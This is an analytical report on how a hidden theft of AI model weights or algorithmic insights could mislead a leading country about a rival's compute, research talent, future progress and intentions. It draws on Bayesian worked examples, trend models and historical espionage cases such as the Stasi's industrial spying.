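# Misjudging a rival AI program whose progress comes from hidden theft

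## How a hidden theft changes what a rival can do and what an observer sees

Governments and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) watch one another closely. They test a rival's models, estimate how many chips it has, and read its papers to judge how far ahead or behind it is. Sometimes the rival makes a capability jump, meaning an improvement larger or faster than the observer had forecast. The obvious explanation is that the rival has stronger researchers or more computing power than anyone thought.

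The rival may also have stolen something. "Hidden theft" here means a theft the victim has not discovered and so cannot use to explain the rival's progress. The victim can then be right about what the rival now has but wrong about how the rival got it. Most of what the victim wants to know about the coming years depends on how the rival got it.

### What the taker gets

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called model weights. A developer produces the weights by training, which requires data, algorithmic know-how, and compute, the computing power needed to train, run and experiment with models. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organization RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent per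 thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These figures are old, but the gap between training and running costs explains why someone would want to steal the weights.

RAND counted only two things a thief needs besides the weights to run a stolen model: enough compute and the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights file. Someone replying in the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* made the same guess, because the file at least lists the blocks of numbers and their sizes, probably with useful names attached. So the thief may need to do some engineering before the model runs.

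A thief who steals a model's weights does not get the people who trained it, the training data, or any chips. The thief is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model, except that the stolen model is better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download but keep back the training code and datasets. Someone who downloads the weights can run, study and modify the model, but is still a long way from being able to train its successor.

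A rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a case in which training compute levels off while developers use a hundred times more compute to run their models. In that case, a thief who wanted to use the model as widely as its owner does would avoid the cost of training but face running costs well above it.

A rival can also steal algorithmic know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines this as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. It covers how to design and train a model, refine it after training, and run it cheaply. For language models between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

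The same paper contrasts the "immediate, deployable capability" of stolen weights with the "generative advantage" of a stolen insight. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make the model more useful. A spy who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but the spy's employer could have used it to improve every language model it trained from then on, provided it had the compute, data and engineers to train any. An employer without those could have done little with the method except sell it.

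Finally, distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires access to the other model's answers but not to its weights. The taker gets its own model, which imitates some of the original's skill, but must supply its own chips, engineers and starting model.

A rival's home-grown capability is what it can produce with its own people, methods, data and compute. Stolen insights raise this capability, but stolen weights mostly don't. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief of weights can copy a model's capabilities while "bypassing the underlying research entirely", and so wipe out what may be years of advantage. This is true of what the thief can now run, but the thief still hasn't learned to do the research it bypassed.

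Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post on threat models, thinks a thief would learn the architecture "but not much else", with two exceptions. A model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal trade secrets when asked, and an attacker skilled enough to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too.

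The larger exception is that models can do research. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that this makes unreleased models the most valuable ones to steal, since developers use them internally to help build the next generation. Banerjee imagines a stolen model that makes AI research five times as fast. A thief with such a model would gain something like research staff after all, though only as many as its chips could run. The better models become at research, the weaker the claim that stealing weights doesn't improve a thief's own ability to develop AI.

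### Why the victim might not know

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. RAND gives two more reasons to expect slow discovery. It says that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The first claim has weaker support than it appears to, because the study RAND cites measured how long secret software flaws survive, not how long intrusions last. Outsiders cannot check the experts' claim, which also concerns only what the public learned. A victim may know of a theft and never announce it.

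The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND expects their size to make unauthorized copying easier to notice or stop. Insights don't have this protection. Participants in a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that some of the field's most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, which a victim has little chance of detecting.

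Some information about AI companies' current security is public. Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Level 3 security should stop criminal gangs but does not reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

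Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one or arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, but those models leaked publicly, so their owners could see them. The lack of confirmed thefts is almost as consistent with some undiscovered thefts as with none. Banerjee points out that if a thief offers a stolen model to the public, the owner can test whether the model is its own. The owner has much less evidence to examine if the thief keeps the model for private use.

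### Four judgments after a jump

An observer who sees a rival jump ahead judges four things, often without separating them: what the rival has now, what it can develop on its own (its home-grown capability), how its capability is expected to change over the coming months or years (its trajectory), and what it wants.

Published assessments cover the same points. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, examined Chinese funding, regulation, talent, adoption, model performance and compute. It concluded that Chinese generative models were probably three to six months behind American ones, and that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States on its own schedule. The lag describes what China had, the talent and compute describe how able it was, and the forecast about overtaking the United States describes its trajectory. On China's intentions, Just Security, a law and policy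 site, quotes the US intelligence community's judgment, in its 2025 threat assessment, that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

These judgments do not rest on equally good evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that measuring a lead takes a clear view of other countries' models, chip production and overall progress. Models are usually the easiest to observe, because outsiders can test the answers of a model that people use. Talent and chip stocks are harder to observe, and intentions are hardly visible at all, so observers infer them from the model. They reason that a country with a system this good must have the researchers and compute to build it, that it will therefore build more, and that it must have had a purpose in doing all this quietly. If the country secretly stole the system, observers can still be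 right about what the system does, but it no longer shows that the country could have built it, and their conclusions about future systems and intentions lose their support.

### Countries A and B

In a hypothetical case, country A leads in AI. Country B has one sixth of A's compute but equally good methods, so it gets the same performance from the same compute. At first, B's best system matches what A had 12 months earlier. Three months later, A sees B running a system only two months behind A's best.

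The starting numbers are consistent under a simple assumption. Suppose the "effective compute" behind A's best system, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows by a factor *g* each year. With equal methods and one sixth of the compute, B trails by log 6 / log *g* years, which is exactly 12 months if *g* is 6. Real growth may be faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite gains of about threefold a year from algorithms and fivefold from training compute, or fifteenfold together, which would put B about eight months behind. Just Security gives an average Chinese lag of about seven months since 2023, with the United States holding roughly 74 percent of global compute, so A and B are simplified but plausible.

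In the three months of the jump, A made three months of progress and B made thirteen, since B matched A's three and also narrowed the gap by ten. B moved more than four times as fast as A, with a sixth of A's compute.

B copied the weights of a system that A had finished two months earlier. The system had to be recent because, as AI Frontiers notes, a follower that waits for a model's public release before stealing it remains a follower. B's chips, staff and methods have not changed, and A does not know about the theft.

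| What A asks | What A concludes from the jump | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| What does B have now? | A system two months behind A's best | The same |
| How able is B? | It has far more compute, or far better methods, than A had thought | One sixth of A's compute and methods equal to A's, as before |
| Where is B heading? | On its recent pace, past A within weeks | B's own work is still about 12 months behind, and another such jump would probably take another theft |
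| What does B want? | To overtake A, through a crash program it kept secret | The jump cannot settle this; B wanted A's system enough to steal it |

Two of these rows need qualification. A is right about the quality of B's system but could still be wrong about how many copies B can run. If A assumes that B can run as many as a country that had trained such a system itself, it will overrate what B can do with the system this year.

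The row on intentions raises a different problem. A's suspicion of B may be justified, since stealing a rival's best system is an unfriendly act. But A bases this suspicion on a crash program that does not exist, and it will prepare for that program. If A then speeds up its own work for safety, B has reason to feel less safe and do the same. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe.

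A might also avoid these errors. If it has good independent evidence about B's chips, such as import records or satellite images of data centers, it might refuse to revise its estimate based on one model alone. A would then be unable to explain how B built the model, which is one of the better reasons to look for a theft.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody can study a theft of leading-edge model weights while it is still hidden, so the evidence has to come from similar cases. Each case needs to be labeled as hidden theft, known theft, or no theft before it can be used as evidence.

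Past thefts provide the closest evidence. Soviet spies took American atomic bomb secrets in the 1940s, and officials in Washington did not know how much had been taken when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the main sources, confessed early in 1950. Historians can therefore compare what Americans thought of Soviet science while the theft was largely hidden with what they thought once it was known. The case has two weaknesses as a guide. A stolen bomb design resembles an algorithmic insight more than a set of model weights, since the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make plutonium before it could build a bomb. The historical record also contains only thefts that were eventually discovered, so it omits the best-hidden ones, which matter most here.

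In the late 1950s, American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would build many more long-range missiles than it did, an error that involved no theft. Several of these forecasts were National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), formal judgments agreed among the US intelligence agencies, with dissents recorded. The forecasts are useful for seeing how analysts get from a few sightings to a rival's industrial strength, future arsenal and plans, and how far wrong each step can go. They are not evidence that hidden theft makes such errors worse. If anything, they are a reason not to blame theft for mistakes that analysts make anyway.

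eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation of American models. This dispute involves AI but differs from hidden theft, because the victims know, or believe they know, what the rival took, and it was the models' answers rather than their weights. It still shows how observers divide the credit for a rival's progress between copying and competence when both are plainly present and the judgment affects money and policy.

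## Inferring a rival's talent and compute from one jump

Country A has watched country B go from 12 months behind to 2 months behind in a single quarter. What A can infer about B's researchers and chips depends on what caused the jump, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh the possible causes. A gives each cause a starting probability, called a prior, and multiplies it by the chance that the cause would produce such a jump. A then scales the products so that they add up to 100 percent. The results, called posteriors, are the probabilities A should assign to the causes after seeing the jump.

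### Four possible causes

Suppose A considers four explanations for B's apparent jump. B may have stolen a model, found better methods, or obtained compute that A doesn't know about. Or B may have made only ordinary progress that looked like a jump, perhaps because the tests overstated its new model's abilities. The numbers below are invented, and the posteriors are rounded.

| Cause | Prior | Chance of the jump under this cause | Product | Posterior | Posterior if A ruled out theft beforehand |
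|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 5% | 80% | 0.040 | 31% | 0% |
| Better methods | 15% | 30% | 0.045 | 35% | 51% |
| Hidden compute | 10% | 30% | 0.030 | 23% | 34% |
| Ordinary progress | 70% | 2% | 0.014 | 11% | 16% |

Before the jump, theft was the least likely of the four explanations. Now it is about as likely as better methods, because a theft would very probably produce a jump like this one. Ordinary progress drops from 70 percent to 11 percent because it so rarely produces such a jump. Better methods and hidden compute together have a 58 percent probability.

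If A was certain beforehand that nobody had stolen anything, then after seeing the same jump it assigns a combined probability of 84 percent to better methods and hidden compute. A's arithmetic is correct, but it has left out theft as a possible cause. Bayes' rule therefore divides theft's 31 percent among the other causes in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

Accurate intelligence about chips can make this worse. Suppose B's progress comes from theft, and A correctly establishes that B has no hidden compute. If A still considers theft possible, its probability for theft rises to 40 percent and for better methods to 45 percent. If A has ruled theft out, its probability for better methods rises from 51 to 76 percent, which makes A much surer of a false conclusion about B's researchers.

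### Explaining away

The table treats the causes as exclusive, but B could steal a model and also have excellent researchers. Even when two causes of an event can occur together, learning that one occurred can make the other less likely. Computer scientists who study causal reasoning call this "explaining away". *The Cognitive Processing of Causal Knowledge* (Morris, Cork and Neapolitan, 2013) gives an example in which Mr. Holmes hears that his burglar alarm has gone off and concludes that he has probably been robbed. Then he learns of an earthquake. Earthquakes have set off his alarm before, so this one accounts for the alarm and makes a burglary much less likely. It does so by removing most of his reason to believe there was a burglary, not by deterring burglars.

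Conversely, if Holmes had been sure there was no earthquake, the alarm would have been stronger evidence of a burglar. Likewise, when A wrongly rules out theft, it treats the jump as stronger evidence of the rival's talent and compute.

If A later discovers the theft, it may need to lower its opinion of B almost to where it was before the jump. In this example, "hidden strength" means better methods or extra compute and has a prior of 25 percent, while the prior for theft stays at 5 percent. The two are independent. Theft alone would set off a jump 80 percent of the time and hidden strength alone 30 percent, and there is a separate 2 percent chance of a jump from ordinary progress. After the jump, A should put the probability of hidden strength at about 66 percent. Proof of the theft would lower that to 26 percent, while proof that there was no theft would raise it to 84 percent.

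So discovering a theft mostly removes the jump as evidence and leaves A with whatever it believed about B before. It doesn't show that B is incompetent. This assumes that theft is independent of a program's strength. If weak programs steal more often than strong ones, proof of theft should leave A's estimate of B lower than it was before the jump, and if only strong programs can carry out such a theft, the estimate should end up higher.

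Psychologists had described the same pattern by 1972, when Harold Kelley called it discounting. People become less confident in one cause of an event when they learn that another was present. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, cites the psychologist Hilton's point that discounting applies when several causes could each account for an event, but not when the event needed all of them and people simply leave some out of the explanation. Theft and training chips could each account for B having the model, so a discovered theft is a reason to doubt that B had the chips to train it. Running the model takes chips even if it was stolen, so the theft is not a reason to doubt that B has the chips to run it.

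People may discount about as much as they should, although researchers took a well-known set of experiments as a sign that they discount too little. Subjects read an essay defending Fidel Castro's government in Cuba and tended to think the writer favored Castro, even when told that the writer had been instructed to take that side. Morris and colleagues recount that Morris and Larrick repeated the studies in 1995 and asked subjects for their own probabilities at each step. Subjects thought that most people, but not all, would obey such an instruction. Once Morris and Larrick allowed for this, their subjects discounted about as much as Bayes' rule required.

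If that result carries over to intelligence analysts, it is only mildly reassuring. Subjects in the Castro studies knew about the instruction, whereas an analyst who doesn't know about a theft can discount perfectly for the known causes and still reach the wrong answer.

### Turning months into multiples

So far A has only asked which cause is likely. It will also want to know how much better B's methods must be, or how many more chips B must have. To estimate either, A needs a way to convert a lead in months into compute.

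Improvements in algorithmic efficiency are usually measured by compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines this as the ratio between the compute that two methods need to reach the same performance. If an old method needs three times as much compute as a new one, the new method has a gain of three. Doubling efficiency therefore raises a developer's effective compute as much as doubling its compute does.

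Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly efficiency grows. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale and fitted the formula

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b*, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. For leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

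Suppose that A's compute stays constant, so that all of A's progress comes from this sixfold growth in efficiency. B closed ten months of the gap, which is equivalent to a gain of 6^(10/12), or about 4.5 times. A therefore concludes that B has become 4.5 times as efficient relative to A, or that B has 4.5 times as much compute as A had thought. Before the jump, A estimated the product of B's compute and efficiency at a sixth of its own. Now A estimates it at about three quarters.

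A cannot tell from a single jump how much of the 4.5 came from compute and how much from efficiency. B could have slightly more than doubled both. The two are also hard to separate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an informal essay, points out that developers do a lot of engineering just to keep ever faster chips busy. From outside, a company that does this well appears only to have bought more compute, though much of its growth came from skill. B's entire 4.5 came from theft rather than growth in its own compute or efficiency.

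### How far to trust the multiple

The figure of 4.5 is less exact than it looks, because the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues find depends on which Llama family they use to estimate *k*. They get about fourfold a year from Llama 2 and twentyfold from Llama 3.1. B's ten months amount to a factor of 3 at the first rate and 12 at the second. The full range of uncertainty is wider, from no gain to fiftyfold a year.

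Holding A's compute constant is also unrealistic. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. If A's training compute grew fourfold a year on top of a sixfold gain in efficiency, ten months of progress would amount to a factor of about 14. Spending is a poor proxy for training compute because it also covers running models, but it is clear enough that the faster A progresses, the more hidden strength it will attribute to a rival that catches up.

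A more basic problem is that A can safely use the formula on B's model only if it already knows that B trained the model itself. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimates of progress because part of those models' capability comes from someone else's compute, and for a stolen model, all of it does.

Outsiders get compute wrong even without theft. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

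Vladimir Nesov, who makes estimates of this kind, had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 models. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov revised the estimate by changing several assumptions at once. Anthropic might have trained with a more precise number format, in which a chip does fewer operations per second, left its chips idle for more of the time when running the model, and used less text per model parameter. The new estimate was about 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips instead of 50,000, and about a quarter of the operations. Nesov also noted that Kaplan's figure covers most of the models, so the very largest may have used more.

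This case involves no theft, and anyone can study the company's prices and products. A careful outsider still misjudged the number of operations by a factor of roughly four, about the size of the change that A believes it has detected in B. The direction of the error also matters, because outsiders who assume ordinary methods will explain a strong model by crediting its developer with too much compute.

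Kaplan's data also show how much a developer can gain without a better base model. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137. The extra capability in o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index scores came from different test setups, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole 22-point gap. So a rival could make a jump without theft by improving a stage of training that outsiders hardly see.

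### Catching up without stealing

The four causes in A's table omit a common one, which is that B may have learned from A legally, or at least without breaking into anything. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute stay close behind them. It considers three routes: finding better methods, copying the leaders' ideas, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

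Epoch AI doubts that the poorer developers will out-invent the richer ones. Testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, and the leading companies can pay more for talent. Some methods also save a larger share of compute in larger training runs, so two developers with the same methods can differ in efficiency just because one trains at a larger scale. The formula of Ho and colleagues does not allow for this.

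Copying ideas works better and can be fast. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came fairly close to matching the Google DeepMind protein-folding system. OpenAI announced o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with 4 × 10^24 operations, against a guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. If outsiders overestimated o1's training compute as they did Claude's, the true difference was smaller.

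Epoch AI thinks the largest gains come from distillation. A developer can get useful results by training on about 4 billion tokens of another model's output, which is very little by the standards of AI training. The evidence on how much compute this saves is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat its best open rivals of the same size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training method. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" without closing it. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use, so part of an apparent jump may not be real.

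A factor of 4.5 is well within "several times", so B could have made its whole jump by distilling A's models, without stolen weights or secret data centers. But if B had been distilling all along, its original 12-month lag already included the benefit, and only some new source of outputs would explain a sudden gain. B also had little time, because its entire jump took three months and Epoch AI supposes that a new training run takes about that long even when the developer knows exactly what to do.

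The compute needed to match a known result may also fall faster than the frontier advances. The forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts the possible rate for followers at ten times Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold per year. A commenter converted some of the figures to a 16- to 26-fold fall in cost per year and thought that even these overstated how fast followers improve. But if the rate is well above sixfold, a follower that closes a gap quickly is less surprising than A's table implies.

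The rival may also have hidden compute. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. A country that learned from such data that it had underestimated its rival's chip supply would not need to assume theft to explain a good model.

### Why theft should not be the default

One objection to considering theft at all is that it is a very convenient explanation. It accounts for almost any jump, it flatters the victim, and a lack of evidence does little to rule out hidden theft. An observer who assumes theft every time will underrate capable rivals and sometimes accuse innocent ones.

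In the example, the jump was 80 percent likely under theft and only about 9 percent likely under the other three causes combined, so seeing it multiplies the odds of theft by about 8.5. A's conclusion then depends heavily on its prior. The table below varies the prior for theft while keeping the other causes in the same proportions to one another.

| Prior for theft | Theft after the jump | Better methods or hidden compute after the jump |
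|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84% |
| 1% | 8% | 78% |
| 5% | 31% | 58% |
| 10% | 49% | 43% |
| 20% | 68% | 27% |

Nobody has a good way to choose a row. The prior is the probability that this rival stole a recent model, escaped notice, and put the model to use, all within the right few months. That is much less likely than some state stealing something from some AI company. The lack of publicly confirmed weight thefts also favors a low prior, but only weakly.

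Even with a prior of 5 percent, A's posterior probability of theft is only 31 percent. If A accused B at that level, it would be wrong in more than two cases out of three.

The other inputs matter too. The 80 percent figure is right only if B would use a stolen model where A could see it. If B would probably keep the model hidden, so that theft led to a visible jump only 30 percent of the time, the probability of theft in the original example would be 14 percent. The 2 percent chance that ordinary progress would produce a jump may also be too low. Ho and colleagues built a detector for sudden accelerations in AI progress and tested it on simulated data. When the data contained no acceleration, the detector still reported one 38 percent of the time on average. Their test looked at trends across many models, so the rate doesn't transfer directly to a single rival. But if ordinary progress produced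 an apparent jump 20 percent of the time, it would become the leading explanation at 55 percent, and theft would fall to 16 percent.

None of this justifies giving theft a prior of zero. Under Bayes' rule, a cause with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever A learns later, even if A finds a copy of its own model on B's servers. Starting theft at 1 percent instead lowers A's belief in better methods or hidden compute only from 84 percent to 78, and A can still update on later evidence of a theft.

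## Forecasting a rival whose gain may not repeat

Whatever country A decides about the cause of B's jump, it still has to forecast where B will be in a year. That depends on whether the jump was a one-time gain or the start of faster progress. After a one-time gain, B would progress at its old pace, ten months ahead of A's earlier forecast, but with a lasting rise in its growth rate, it would pull further ahead of that forecast every quarter. A can't tell which has happened on the day it sees the jump.

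### Level and growth rate

Statisticians often describe the difference with the local linear trend model. Suppose A tests B's best system once a quarter and scores it in months of A's own usual progress. The model has three equations:

*y*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

*μ*ₜ = *μ*ₜ₋₁ + *ν*ₜ₋₁ + *ξ*ₜ

*ν*ₜ = *ν*ₜ₋₁ + *ζ*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the score in quarter *t*, *μ* is B's true level, and *ν* is the slope, the amount the level rises in an ordinary quarter. The other three terms are random shocks. A testing error, *ε*, affects only one score. A shock to the level, *ξ*, happens once, but B keeps the gain. A shock to the slope, *ζ*, adds the same amount to the level every quarter.

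A expected B to gain 3 months in the quarter, but B gained 13. If A knew B's earlier level and slope exactly, the 10-month surprise is the sum *ε*ₜ + *ξ*ₜ + *ζ*ₜ₋₁, where *ζ* is lagged because a change in slope takes a quarter to affect the level. A can learn only the sum from one score. It has to divide the sum using its earlier beliefs about how common and how large each kind of shock is, and the forecast is very sensitive to the division. If A attributes the whole surprise to level, it expects B to be two months behind next quarter, as now. If it attributes a fifth to slope and the rest to level, it expects B to gain five months next quarter and catch up.

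The next score will greatly narrow the possible explanations for B's jump. B should be about 12 months behind A if the jump was a testing error, about 2 months behind if it was a rise in level, and 8 months ahead if it was a rise in slope. Smaller differences in pace take longer to detect. If each score is typically off by two months, A needs about a year and a half of quarterly scores to tell whether B is matching A's pace or moving at 0.7 times that pace.

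### Three paths for country B

The table compares two interpretations of the jump with a third possibility, in which B steals again every six months. Each theft gives B a model that A finished two months earlier.

| Path | Now | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 2 months behind | 8 ahead | 18 ahead | 38 ahead |
| One-off gain, then 0.7 of A's pace | 2 months behind | 2.9 behind | 3.8 behind | 5.6 behind |
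| Repeated theft, with 0.7 of A's pace in between | 2 months behind | 2.9 behind | 2 behind | 2 behind |

On the first path, B keeps closing ten months every quarter. Few analysts would believe the 38-month figure, but a forecast that B will be eight months ahead by next quarter is alarming and easier to believe. The American missile forecasts of the late 1950s rested on evidence about as thin. B would also pass A in under three weeks, long before the next quarterly score, so A seems to have no time to check the forecast that most needs checking.

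On the second path, B moves at only 0.7 of A's speed, though it used to keep pace, because it has less of A's published work to follow at two months behind than the year's worth it had at 12 months behind. The 0.7 is an assumption between two extremes. If B can run the stolen model but can't improve it, B's best system gets no better until B's own work catches up with the stolen model ten months later, and B is then 12 months behind again. If B can build on the stolen model as fast as A builds on the original, it stays two months behind.

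On the third path, B falls to 3.8 months behind before each new theft brings it back to two months. Theft alone can never put B ahead, because A must finish a model before B can copy it. For the first few months, this path is identical to the second. After a year or two, an observer who doesn't know about the thefts will see B staying close behind A. The observer will have B's speed about right but will probably conclude that B can sustain it without A.

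### What East Germany gained from spying

Economists have measured how theft affected later ability in at least one case. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) examines what East Germany gained from spying on Western industry between 1970 and 1989. The West knew that East Germany spied, but the theft was mostly hidden because West German authorities exposed few of the industrial informants.

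The evidence comes from a database kept by the Stasi, the East German security ministry. The database survived the fall of the regime by luck. An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes 189,725 items of scientific and technical information, each with a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign items to 16 industrial sectors. For each sector they estimated total factor productivity, the part of output that labor and capital do not account for. They then tested whether sectors that received more stolen information over three years, relative to their output, narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They controlled for patents on both sides and for the initial gap.

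In the 2017 version, one standard deviation more stolen information narrowed the productivity gap by 6.9 percentage points. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a think tank's summary of the research, gives 7.3. Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items, and it was largest in sectors already close to West Germany's technological frontier. As a check, Glitz and Meyersson looked for the same pattern in 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the Stasi's stolen information, and found no sign of it.

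The total effect is less certain. The published version estimates that without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. In the 2017 version, West German productivity was 189 percent higher than East German productivity in 1989 and would have been about 195 percent higher without espionage, which would lower the East German share by only about 2 percent. Electronics, the Stasi's main target, gained much more. West German productivity in that sector was 416 percent higher, and would have been an estimated 562 percent higher without the spying. Even so, after two decades of intensive theft, East German electronics had less than a fifth of West Germany's productivity.

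The Stasi may have sent spies wherever it expected East Germany to catch up or fall behind, which could bias estimates of the effect of espionage. Glitz and Meyersson therefore also estimated the effect using informants who stopped reporting, often perhaps because they had retired or changed jobs. This estimate was more than twice as large as the main one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The result suggests that East German industry depended on a continuing supply of stolen information.

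The equation assumes stolen knowledge is permanent, so a single batch raises the level of productivity, but growth stays higher only with further batches. The fitted results suggest that the gains may be less durable. When a sector's gap was narrower than usual for that sector, about 59 percent of the difference tended to disappear within three years. At that rate, a gain of 6.9 points would shrink by about 4 points in three years without new information. The real loss may be smaller, because errors in measuring productivity would create some of the same pattern.

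Spying also tended to crowd out East Germany's own research, as measured by patents in Glitz and Meyersson's study. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the whole program a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs, and money went into stealing technology instead of developing it. Glitz and Meyersson think the productivity gains made it a success overall. Both views can be right about different periods, since a country can gain from theft for years while its own research weakens. This gives A another reason to expect B's own pace to fall after the jump.

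The optical company Carl Zeiss Jena shows how easily outsiders can mistake theft for talent. In 2000, Kogut and Zander compared it with its West German counterpart and credited it with "remarkable competence" in innovation under socialism. But the company received stolen material worth more than 8 million Deutsche Mark between 1977 and 1989, and the Stasi had set up a branch office inside it. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Zeiss applied for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered some of the technology in 1988. A company that can order each new generation of technology from spies is on the third path.

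East Germany is an imperfect guide to the present. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, points to East Germany's planned economy, the Western trade embargo and the change in spying methods since then. The embargo probably made stolen information more valuable, because the country had few legal ways to get the same technology.

### Why copied weapons disappoint

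Gilli and Gilli (2018) are more pessimistic about copying weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, they argue that military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* and challenged British superiority at sea, but China has struggled to build fighters that rival America's. Germany mostly imitated openly, while China's copying includes known theft, and American officials have long accused it of stealing aircraft designs.

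The two political scientists write in War on the Rocks, a national security website, that very small flaws can cause a modern aircraft to fail or leave it vulnerable to enemy countermeasures. Engineers remove these flaws through years of testing and refinement, and a thief doesn't gain that experience by taking the drawings. Theft can still lead to lasting gains, as it did when the Soviet Union copied its first atomic bomb and went on to develop designs of its own.

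Stolen model weights avoid most of this problem. The copy is identical to the original, so it has no manufacturing flaws, and it runs on suitable chips whether or not the thief understands it. The thief's initial gain can therefore be faster and more complete than it would be from copying a weapon. The Gillis' argument applies better to training the next model, which depends on a huge number of details that the weights mostly don't reveal.

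### Whether a stolen model can raise the growth rate

A stolen model that can do AI research might help the thief build its next model even if the theft can't be repeated. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that if China stole a superhuman automated researcher, America's advantage would disappear. Such a theft would speed up China's later AI progress as well as raise its current capability.

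In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) agrees that an American lead in models is illusory if China can steal it overnight, but thinks America's roughly ninefold advantage in compute is more durable. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI.

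By the same relationship, A, with six times B's compute, would do research about 2.5 times as fast as B. B would then move at about 0.4 of A's pace and be about nine months behind after a year. To reach the 0.7 in the table, B would need considerable help from something besides its chips, such as ideas that A publishes.

Theft can thus speed B up and still leave it slower than A. A has the same automated researcher, can run many more copies of it, and will probably have a better one soon. To overtake A, B would need far more compute or much better methods, unless A slowed down. Harjas's worry is strongest if A does slow down, because a leader that plans to use its lead for safety work must actually have that lead.

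### If the leader slows down

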